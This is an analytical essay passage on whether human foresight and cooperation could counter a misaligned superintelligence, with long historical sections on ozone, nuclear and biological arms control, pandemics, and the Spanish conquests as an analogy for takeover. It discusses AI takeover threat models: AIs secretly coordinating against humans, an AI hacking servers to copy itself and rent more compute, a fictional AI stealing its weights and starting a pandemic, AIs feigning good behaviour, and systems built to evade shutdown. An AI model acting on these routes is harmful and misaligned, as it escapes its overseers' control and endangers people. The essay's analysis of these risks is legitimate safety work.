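Karnofsky's argument doesn't rely on step 4 of the ape comparison, that a large mental superiority brings control, so it avoids several of the objections to that step. Barak and Edelman's doubts about superhuman long-range planning don't apply, because the AIs he describes plan no better than people do. Vinding's account of human success even supports Karnofsky's argument. If humans became powerful because many ordinary minds built on one another's work, then a second population of such minds, with access to everything the first has written, ought to be able to do the same.

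The argument instead requires the AIs to act together, which Karnofsky assumed. He asked what would happen if, "for some weird reason", humans consistently designed AIs that coordinated to overthrow them, and left the reasons for other essays. He considered the objection that companies and governments with their own AIs would keep one another in check, and replied that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs on every side prefer each other to the humans. He said little about how the AIs would organize, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

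Millions of AIs of ordinary human ability would find it hard to keep a conspiracy secret, especially from investigators with AI tools. They would also depend on server farms that people could attack or disconnect, which is why Karnofsky thought they would need a headquarters. His scenario assumes less about how intelligent the AIs are, but human planning, bargaining and cooperation would be considerably more effective against them than against a superintelligence.

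Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because the world would still be full of computers. Carl Shulman, who advised him on the essay, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that hacked into a few servers could copy itself, recruit some people and start earning money to rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like a group of investors renting computers to trade shares.

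### Whether the abilities ever help

The strong version of the reply is that human planning and cooperation never help against a superintelligence. The moderate version is that they help only while the AI still needs humans or humans can stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares more or less hold the strong version about resistance and bargaining, but not about prevention. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* they write that humanity "is capable of quite a lot" when enough people understand the problem. They propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Such a treaty would require foresight, negotiation, a very broad coalition and enforceable law, which are the abilities the objection points to. They disagree with the objectors largely about when people must use these abilities.

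They also accept that a new superintelligence would depend on human industry for a while, using existing computers, robots and DNA laboratories to build better ones until it was self-sufficient. In principle this gives humans leverage, though formal models of bargaining suggest that it would shrink as the AI needed them less. In practice, the AI could need people's machines without needing their consent, and people can't bargain over a use of their machines that they don't know about.

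A long period of dependence would give people more time to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that minds thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour, so the whole trip would be only two and a half times as fast.

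They expect a superintelligence to shorten the remaining hour as well, by extracting more from old data, running many tests at once or building faster laboratories. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers did not test it during a solar eclipse until 1919, but careful thinkers could already tell that it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. Their other main example, the Human Genome Project, supports them less. Researchers improved their methods and finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule, which is impressive for a large public project, but thirteen years is still a long time. The examples make it plausible that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than humans do, but we can't tell from them whether its period of dependence would last weeks or years.

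The time available for building defences could be short too. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that the scenario *AI 2027* underrates such defences. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replies that people may not have the technical ability to build the necessary tools until 2028, and that by then a misaligned AI might already be undermining the people building them. Methods for stopping an AI are also immature. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), strong systems run across many computers, so they can't be stopped by unplugging one machine, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

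The moderate version is much easier to defend, and it is enough to justify most of what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. It also leaves more for humans to do, because anything that keeps an AI dependent on people or easy to stop extends the time in which planning and cooperation work.

### What would count against the argument

Whatever defence someone proposes, a defender of the strong version can say that a smarter opponent would find a way around it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, complain that this style of reasoning can't be falsified. They write that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence and isn't. Their complaint deserves an answer, even though they have a commercial interest in making it, since their critics say their work will destroy the world.

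This argument is hard to test, partly because of how superintelligence is defined. If a superintelligence is far better than people at strategy, then any AI that people defeat doesn't count as one. Concealment makes testing harder still, because an AI that behaves well might be harmless or might be waiting to act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable is able to solve a famous mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, when it finishes training. It then steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. If a real system with the same mathematical ability did no such harm, a defender of the argument could say that it lacked Sable's talent for strategy, and researchers could test that claim. But if the defender said that the system was waiting to act, good behaviour could no longer count as evidence against the argument.

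"It would find a way" is more reasonable as a statement about probability. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to power, each with a one in ten chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, and blocking any single route lowers it only slightly. But if the AI tries the routes one after another, and each failure has an even chance of alerting people who then shut it down permanently, its chance of success falls to about 18 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends heavily on whether failed attempts expose the AI. A superintelligence would presumably discard most bad plans before trying them, but only those it could recognize as bad in advance.

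There is also evidence that superhuman skill can coexist with large blind spots. In 2022 researchers trained programs to defeat KataGo, the best open-source Go program, which normally beats the best humans easily. According to Scientific American, the new programs beat KataGo regularly even though human amateurs could beat them, and people who studied the programs' tricks could use those tricks to beat KataGo too. In *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" and call the idea "Hollywood logic". They mean flaws such as an inability to understand love, and they are surely right about those. The Go result still counts against the general claim that the stronger player always wins. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the researchers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, and it couldn't study them in return.

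Defenders of this argument answer the charge that it is unfalsifiable by saying that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. They argue that the mice clearly wouldn't stay in charge, even though nobody could predict what day the human residents would take over or what government they would set up. They admit that such predictions aren't certain.

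The example is persuasive partly because people have plenty of experience of mice. It also starts late, when humans already live in the city and presumably do all its work, so the mice rule in name only. People today do most of the world's physical work and control its armies. The mouse city better fits a society that has already handed these over to AI.

A second reply, in the discussion of *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, is that some versions of the case state their premises one by one, so critics can attack each of them. The commenter cites Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, but concedes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

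The case would be weaker if monitors kept catching deception by more capable systems as the gap between them grew, or if copies of an AI regularly reported one another's misconduct. It would also be weaker if, in realistic contests lasting months, extra intelligence beyond some level added little. The opposite findings would strengthen the case, and researchers can look for all of these in systems that are not yet superintelligent.

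Yudkowsky and Soares would object that success with an AI people can safely test is weak evidence about one that could kill everyone, because the two situations differ. Kraus replies that they don't clearly explain why they expect such a sharp break between the two. A commenter on *The problem*, an essay that makes a similar case, complains that it implicitly assumes very fast progress and so leaves out important steps. If AI improves gradually, people can use each generation as some evidence about the next and check the claim that humans would lose, but after a sudden leap they may have no such evidence until it is too late to use.

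## Humanity's record on threats it saw coming

A treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose would require governments to act against a danger before it had done serious harm. People have faced that problem before, with mixed results. The table covers six well-known threats and a lesser-known one, gene splicing. A warning counts as credible if a qualified person made a case specific enough for others to act on.

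| Threat | First credible warning | First effective action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1987 | Production of the worst chemicals down about 99 percent |
| Year 2000 bug | 1971 | Late 1990s | About $300 billion spent, only minor failures |
| Nuclear arms race | 1944 | 1970 | Nine nuclear-armed states, about 12,000 warheads, no use in war since 1945 |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | 1975, except in the Soviet Union | A secret Soviet programme for some 20 years |
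| Climate change | 1979 | 2015, only partly effective | Annual carbon dioxide emissions nearly doubled |
| Pandemics | 2003 | December 2020 | About 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 |
| Gene splicing | 1973 | 1974 | Full compliance, but almost no real danger |

Some of these dates are debatable. For example, Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but he expected people to enjoy the warmer climate. Even if the dates are shifted a little, action usually came more than a decade after the warning.

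### Ozone and the year 2000 bug

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol.

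Industry support made the CFC treaty much easier to achieve. Nielsen (2024) recounts in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier. It stood to do well in the new market, so after some hesitation it supported the switch, and other manufacturers followed. Nielsen wonders whether every UN member would have ratified the treaty if DuPont had fought it.

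According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), the ozone layer over Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst point in 2025, down from an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. Wang (2026) reports in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* that the organization's head expects a full recovery within decades. But some of the substitutes trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to cut those as well.

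Compliance was also easy to check, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. This kind of detection depends on measuring stations, and the WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

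Organizations dealt with the year 2000 bug without needing a treaty. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Bob Bemer, a programmer, warned about this in print in 1971, but most organizations did little until the second half of the 1990s. Countries that spent much less than the United States, such as Italy, also had few failures, so some of the work was probably unnecessary. Still, organizations fixed the problem in advance. They knew the exact date, could test a system by setting its clock forward, and had their own businesses to protect.

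### Nuclear weapons

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first bomb. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, to find out whether one far-sighted person had reduced a technological risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), he got several important predictions right but probably changed little. Other physicists withheld sensitive results at his urging until Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several powers then began weapons programmes.

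Szilárd also got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but MIRI reports that the committee Roosevelt set up in response doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration. Either way, Szilárd's warning was a reason to build the bomb first, which shows that foreseeing a dangerous technology can make people hurry to get it.

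Niels Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and negotiate joint control before the race began. He mainly gave Roosevelt the idea that he might be a security risk, though he thought he had made an impression, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies this period for lessons about AI.

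After Hiroshima, the idea became official American policy. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch told a UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). His plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and prevented violators from using a Security Council veto to escape punishment. In December ten members of the commission voted for it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

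Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy, because any one of several obstacles would have been enough to stop it. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. More generally, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet facilities to attack. Stalin had decided to build a bomb anyway. Many American officials weren't very worried about an arms race, since they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the necessary industry and high-grade uranium, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

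The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, was less ambitious and worked better. Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian reactors. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. But Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member of the treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, although Glaser (2025) said in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that it was increasing again.

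Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the lessons for superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly, and the history supports that. But partial enforcement was tolerable for nuclear weapons because the world survived a few extra nuclear states, and it might not survive one misaligned superintelligence.

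### Biological weapons

Governments banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bans possessing them, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the treaty, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001.

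The treaty did help. Most countries have no such weapons, and the norm against them is strong. But the treaty failed to stop a large state that was determined to cheat, which is also the kind of state that could build a superintelligence in secret.

### Climate change and pandemics

In 1979 an American scientific panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Later research has narrowed this range without moving it much. Governments have therefore had a good forecast for more than 40 years, yet emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled since 1979. But the price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s, and UN projections of warming by 2100 under current policies fell from between 3 and 3.5 degrees in 2015 to a little under 3 in 2025. Solar panels became cheap partly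 because governments subsidized them for years, so a cheap substitute can come from foresight as well as luck.

People responded to COVID-19 better than they prepared for it. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown what a new coronavirus could do, and in September 2019 an expert board warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared within months, and most governments were unprepared. But Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorized thoroughly tested vaccines before the end of the year. The response was impressive, but it came after the danger had arrived, and the virus left nearly everyone alive to work on the problem.

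The COVID-19 pandemic has not made prevention much easier to agree on. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but it is still not in force. Members got the votes by postponing the hardest question, according to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have quick access to data on new pathogens. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will get the resulting drugs and vaccines. They also want companies to sign contracts before using the data, because a company that already has the data can refuse later. The United States has left the WHO and is making its own deals with individual countries.

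In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Two months later, the Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). WHO members now aim to finish the negotiations by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). That would be more than seven years after the outbreak of COVID-19, which killed millions of people in rich and poor countries.

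### Researchers who stopped themselves

The fastest response in the table came from scientists. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium, but gave up the plan after another scientist objected. A much easier method of splicing genes appeared in 1973. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and they all did, including those who disagreed. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules in February 1975.

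Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared the conference with efforts to prepare for AI. She found real similarities, since the danger in both cases was new, speculative and hard to reason about. But the scientists were dealing with experiments they could already do, and nobody seems to have been planning for risks 15 years away. They also paused only a few types of experiment, for a matter of months. The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a real one. Grace notes that several participants thought other people's experiments might be dangerous but considered their own safe.

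Szilárd's secrecy campaign also relied on voluntary restraint in a small field, and one physicist's refusal largely ended it. War was approaching in 1939, and the secrecy had no end date. In 1974 the biologists expected to resume work soon, and fear of government regulation gave them a strong reason to show restraint. Public agencies paid for most of the research, and Berg had far less money at stake than AI developers do in 2026. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that commercial pressure and stronger competition would make a consensus like the biologists' harder to reach today.

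### What separated success from failure

Five conditions seem to have mattered: a cheap substitute, few producers, visible harm, compliance that others could verify, and a solution that benefited the people who paid for it. If the costs fall heavily on a few firms and the benefits are spread thinly over everyone, the firms have a strong reason to resist and hardly anyone has a strong reason to oppose them.

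| Threat | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Visible harm | Verifiable | Payers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Yes | Yes | From 1985 | Yes | Yes |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes (repair) | No | No, but easy to test | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear arms race | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Biological weapons | For nuclear powers | Yes | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Climate change | Only recently | No | Slowly | Mostly | Rarely |
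| Pandemics | No | No | During outbreaks | Partly | Partly |
| Superintelligent AI | Partly | For now | No | Partly | Only if they believe the warning |

The table covers few cases, and its conditions were chosen after the fact, so it can't prove much, but it suggests that some conditions matter more than others. Millions of organizations had to fix the year 2000 bug before anything had gone wrong, and they managed it because each was protecting itself. Biological weapons had few producers, and countries with nuclear weapons had little need of them, but those conditions weren't enough to control the weapons when nobody could check compliance.

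Superintelligent AI has fairly good substitutes. Weaker or more specialized systems could provide many of the benefits people want, such as better medicines, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted military superiority. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful.

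The number of producers is also favourable for now, because only a few companies can build the most advanced systems. Nielsen doubts that this will last. GPT-3 was a very expensive model in 2020, but four years later many freely available models were better, and some were fairly cheap to train. The prospects for verification are mixed. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an improved algorithm fits on a memory stick, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge nuclear developments easier to monitor than AI developments.

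AI compares worst with past threats in how visible its harm is. The negotiators of 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but a superintelligence may do nothing obviously terrible until it is too late to negotiate. Nielsen argues that humanity responds better to threats it expects to be worse, but that there are enormous barriers to agreeing on the threat from superintelligence. He adds that some companies are deliberately sowing doubt out of self-interest.

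Who would lose from a ban depends on the same disagreement. A ban would immediately cost developers and their investors a great deal of money, but if they were convinced that a superintelligence would kill them too, they would gain from the ban like everyone else. Overall, AI looks more like nuclear weapons in 1946 than CFCs in 1987, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more realistic model of success than the Montreal Protocol.

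That kind of success might not be enough. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of an escape. The rules would prevent half the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if it immediately destroyed civilization, they would only delay the destruction by about a month.

### The missing failures

Any record of past threats will show that humanity survived them all, whether through skill or luck, because people can't look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone.

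Nuclear war shows why it is hard to infer risk from a record of survival. If the risk had been 0.1 percent a year since 1945, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war would have been about 92 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would have been about 20 percent. An outside observer who saw one world get through those years would therefore have evidence favoring the lower risk by a factor of between four and five. But if a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive in that world to look back would see 80 years without one whichever risk was correct, so they seem to learn nothing from having survived.

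That may go too far. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that the risks were modest. The bias also affects only part of the record, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors and nobody expected the year 2000 bug to kill everyone.

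Near misses are more informative, because people survive to report them. In October 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, reportedly refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false. Both men showed good judgement, but governments were lucky to avoid disaster when so much depended on one officer. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 therefore makes governments look better at managing the danger than they were.

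### Threats that don't respond

Nielsen describes a "safety loop" in which people notice a danger, agree about it and change what they do. He observes that other animals can't do this, which is a good account of how humans differ from apes in these cases. However, the loop has mostly dealt with dangers that don't react to what people do. CFCs have the same effect on ozone whatever diplomats decide, and two-digit dates in software didn't change as programmers searched for them. Viruses do change, and the Omicron variant spread in late 2021 largely because it escaped existing immunity, but they change by blind mutation and can't prepare for a vaccination plan in advance.

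A misaligned superintelligence could interfere with every part of our response, from noticing the danger to acting on it. Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents are probably easier to prevent with nuclear bombs than with AI, because bombs are not complex, adaptive, intelligent systems.

This matters much less for prevention, where the opponents are people, and the record includes many who adapted and argued. Oil companies funded campaigns to cast doubt on climate science, and governments hid weapons programmes. The distinction may become less clear if officials start relying on advanced AI systems for advice about whether to restrict AI.

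The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest case in this record to an intelligent opponent hiding from the rules. Soviet officials blamed the 1979 deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the United States to give up its own biological weapons, investigated that explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible. He and his colleagues could not visit the city until 1992, when they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Investigators needed 13 years to establish what had happened in one accident, even though the people hiding it were no smarter than they were.

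## Indigenous allies and divide and rule in Mexico and Peru

The Aztecs and Incas could lie, make promises and change their plans, as could the opponents who conquered them. Both empires had laws, ambassadors and armies, and their rulers knew how to form coalitions and frighten neighbours into joining them. Their defeat therefore tests the objection better than the fate of apes does. The Spaniards relied heavily on divide and rule, defeating a larger population by allying with some of its factions against others. The conquests show how planning and negotiation can fail against an opponent with smaller advantages than a superintelligent AI would have. They can't show what a superior mind would do, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered.

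### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. He had left Cuba without the governor's permission and needed a great success to escape punishment. His translators soon told him that many cities hated paying tribute to the Aztecs, and the Totonacs of the coast became his first allies. He scuttled his ships so that his men couldn't turn back, and marched inland with 15 horses.

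In September he reached Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans and the Otomi people on their northern frontier fought him in several battles before they made peace. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo considers Tlaxcala the most important ally. It supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors and gave the Spaniards somewhere to retreat to.

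Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, let Cortés into his island capital, Tenochtitlan, in November. Cortés later told the king of Spain that he had arrested Moctezuma within about a week and ruled through him for more than five months. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). The Spaniards were living among perhaps a quarter of a million people, who brought them food, and Cortés sent nobody news of an arrest. He also had a legal motive to invent an early surrender, because the king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. Townsend thinks the arrest probably took place in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés.

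The Aztecs saw this split and tried to use it. But Cortés hurried to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and persuaded most of Narváez's men to join him. While he was away, his soldiers in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés got back in, but Moctezuma died (the sources disagree about who killed him), and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards had to fight their way out along the causeways. Townsend estimates that they lost 400 to 600 of their own men and at least a thousand Tlaxcalan allies. Other estimates are higher.

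Cortés could easily have lost the war that summer. The Aztecs sent envoys to Tlaxcala to propose an alliance against the Spaniards, and a leading Tlaxcalan general, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept. Other leaders distrusted the Aztecs more than they distrusted the Spaniards, and refused. Tlaxcalans later testified that Cortés had promised them a share of the spoils, control of neighbouring towns and freedom from tribute.

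Smallpox had arrived with Narváez's expedition, and it reached the capital that autumn. It killed Moctezuma's successor after less than three months in power, but it also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had argued hardest for the Spanish alliance.

The siege of Tenochtitlan began in late May 1521. Cortés cut off the city's fresh water and used 13 small ships to control the lake. On 30 June the Aztecs ambushed the attackers and captured and sacrificed dozens of Spaniards. Aztec priests predicted that the rest would be dead within days, and most of Cortés's allies went home to wait and see. They came back when the prediction failed, and the city surrendered on 13 August.

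Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, says that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Historians' estimates of the number of allies range from around 50,000 to 200,000. All these numbers come from participants and chroniclers who had reasons to exaggerate, but even with 50,000 allies, Spaniards would have made up only about 2 percent of the army. Kokotajlo has also said that the conquistadors beat empires 10,000 times their size, but this compares Cortés's first 500 men with the whole Aztec population. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the two armies at Tenochtitlan were similar in size, so an explanation of the conquest has to account for how 500 men gained so many allies.

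### Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had probably killed the emperor some years before, and two of his sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, had fought a civil war over the succession, which Atahualpa had just won. He let the Spaniards cross the mountains to Cajamarca, where he had camped with tens of thousands of soldiers, and came to meet them with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed the procession, killed a large share of the attendants and captured Atahualpa.

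Atahualpa's army held back, probably for fear that the Spaniards would kill him. He went on issuing orders from captivity, including one to kill Huáscar, and his subjects delivered an enormous ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro executed Atahualpa anyway in July 1533. Huáscar's supporters in Cuzco, the capital, then welcomed the Spaniards as enemies of Atahualpa's generals, and Pizarro crowned one of these supporters, Manco Inca, as a puppet emperor.

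Peoples the Incas had conquered also joined the Spaniards, including the Huanca of the central highlands, the Cañari of what is now Ecuador and the Chachapoya of the northern forests. One Spanish commander had thousands of Cañari warriors with him, according to *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books.

The Spaniards abused Manco, and in 1536 he escaped and besieged Cuzco. His revolt is an especially useful test because he had spent more than two years among the Spaniards and knew what he was fighting. His forces wiped out four columns of reinforcements. The historian R. Alan Covey, whose work Dyck reviews, gives examples of Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder.

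But the roughly 190 Spaniards in Cuzco held out. They had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first and more than 4,000 later, because two of Manco's brothers and other nobles of his faction changed sides during the siege. Matthew Restall, author of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, thinks Manco would probably have destroyed the garrison if it had had no Andean allies. Manco retreated to Vilcabamba, where the Incas kept a small independent state until 1572.

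### What the allies wanted and what they got

In 1519 nobody thought of "Indians" as a people one could betray, though people in Mexico have since often called the Tlaxcalans traitors. As Townsend notes, the Aztecs' language had no word for "Indians". Tlaxcala's choice to ally with Cortés made sense given what its leaders knew. By his own account, Cortés had burned more than ten of their villages, including one with over 3,000 houses, and they couldn't retaliate against his camp. They could fight the Spaniards and the Aztecs at once, or get one of these powerful enemies to help against the other.

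Spain's indigenous allies didn't realize that it meant to govern directly, but they had good reasons for misjudging Spanish rule. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires usually took tribute from conquered cities and left their politics and religion alone. Tlaxcalans who helped replace the Aztecs could therefore expect another distant overlord at worst, and at best a large share of the new empire.

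| Ally | Reason to join | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Aztec encirclement and Spanish attacks | Self-government under the Spanish crown |
| A faction in Texcoco | Its prince had lost the throne to a brother the Aztecs supported | The prince ruled Texcoco under the Spaniards |
| Manco's faction in Cuzco | Atahualpa's generals had killed many of their relatives | Puppet rule, then revolt |
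| Huanca | Inca rule and occupation by Atahualpa's army | A coat of arms and years of petitions for repayment |
| Cañari | Atahualpa had massacred them | Freedom from tribute for those who served in Cuzco |
| Chachapoya | Inca conquest and deportations | The same exemption in Cuzco, ordinary Spanish rule at home |
| Kaqchikel of Guatemala | War with the K'iche', their neighbours | Revolt against the Spaniards within a year |

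Tlaxcala got the best terms. In 1535 the king promised never to hand it over to a private lord, and an indigenous council ran its affairs. In 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families went to settle Spain's northern frontier in return for noble status and freedom from tribute. At home, Tlaxcala still owed the crown maize every year, Spaniards gradually acquired land there, and epidemics killed most of the population. But it kept its own government until Mexico became independent in 1821, and it is a Mexican state today.

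The Tlaxcalans had to keep bargaining for all this. Carballo describes an illustrated history that one of their envoys took to Philip II, in which local people greet Cortés with turkeys instead of fighting him. An Otomi map of the same events shows Spanish horsemen beheading people.

Kokotajlo wrote that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. In the LessWrong version of his essay, he added that he was no longer sure this was true. The claim fits the Kaqchikel better than Tlaxcala. The Kaqchikel helped Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, defeat the K'iche' in 1524, but he then demanded so much gold that they rebelled. One of their kings, Cahí Ymox, led a second uprising from 1533 to 1535. Tlaxcala probably did better because it stayed useful to Spain. Its soldiers went on fighting for the Spanish from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

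### Who was using whom

Kokotajlo has argued that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey by offering a better Schelling point (an option people choose because they expect others to choose it) than any rival. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, who can include defeated rivals. A force of 500 that doubled with each victory would exceed 100,000 after eight victories.

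The real growth was much less steady. Tlaxcala joined almost at once, and most of the army left after one bad day in June 1521. Still, the model explains why a small initial advantage can have large effects. One commenter on the talk compares conquest to an epidemic, in that above some threshold, how far it spreads depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the conqueror's advantage.

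Many historians would object to the idea that a small force conquered Mexico. Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances. Stefan Rinke, another author in Dyck's review, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. *Indian conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007) collects studies of indigenous peoples as conquerors with their own aims. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of that volume, defenders and critics of Spain both played down the indigenous forces, for different reasons. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew, 2012) traces one Guatemalan town, founded by Nahua, Zapotec and Mixtec invaders, throughout the colonial period.

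On this view, the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards to win an old war. That is a fair description of 1521 but not of 1600, when Spain ruled the Tlaxcalans as well as their defeated enemies. Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another and prevailed. Local rulers had the opportunity, since Cortés had to fight Narváez, and Pizarro's followers fought each other in a civil war in which Inca princes took sides.

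He attributes the result partly to the Spaniards' cunning, but they could also recover from defeat much more easily than the Aztecs or Incas could. A Tlaxcalan or an Inca prince who helped one Spanish faction destroy another removed only a few hundred men, and ships could bring more. Townsend thinks that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have conquered the Aztecs.

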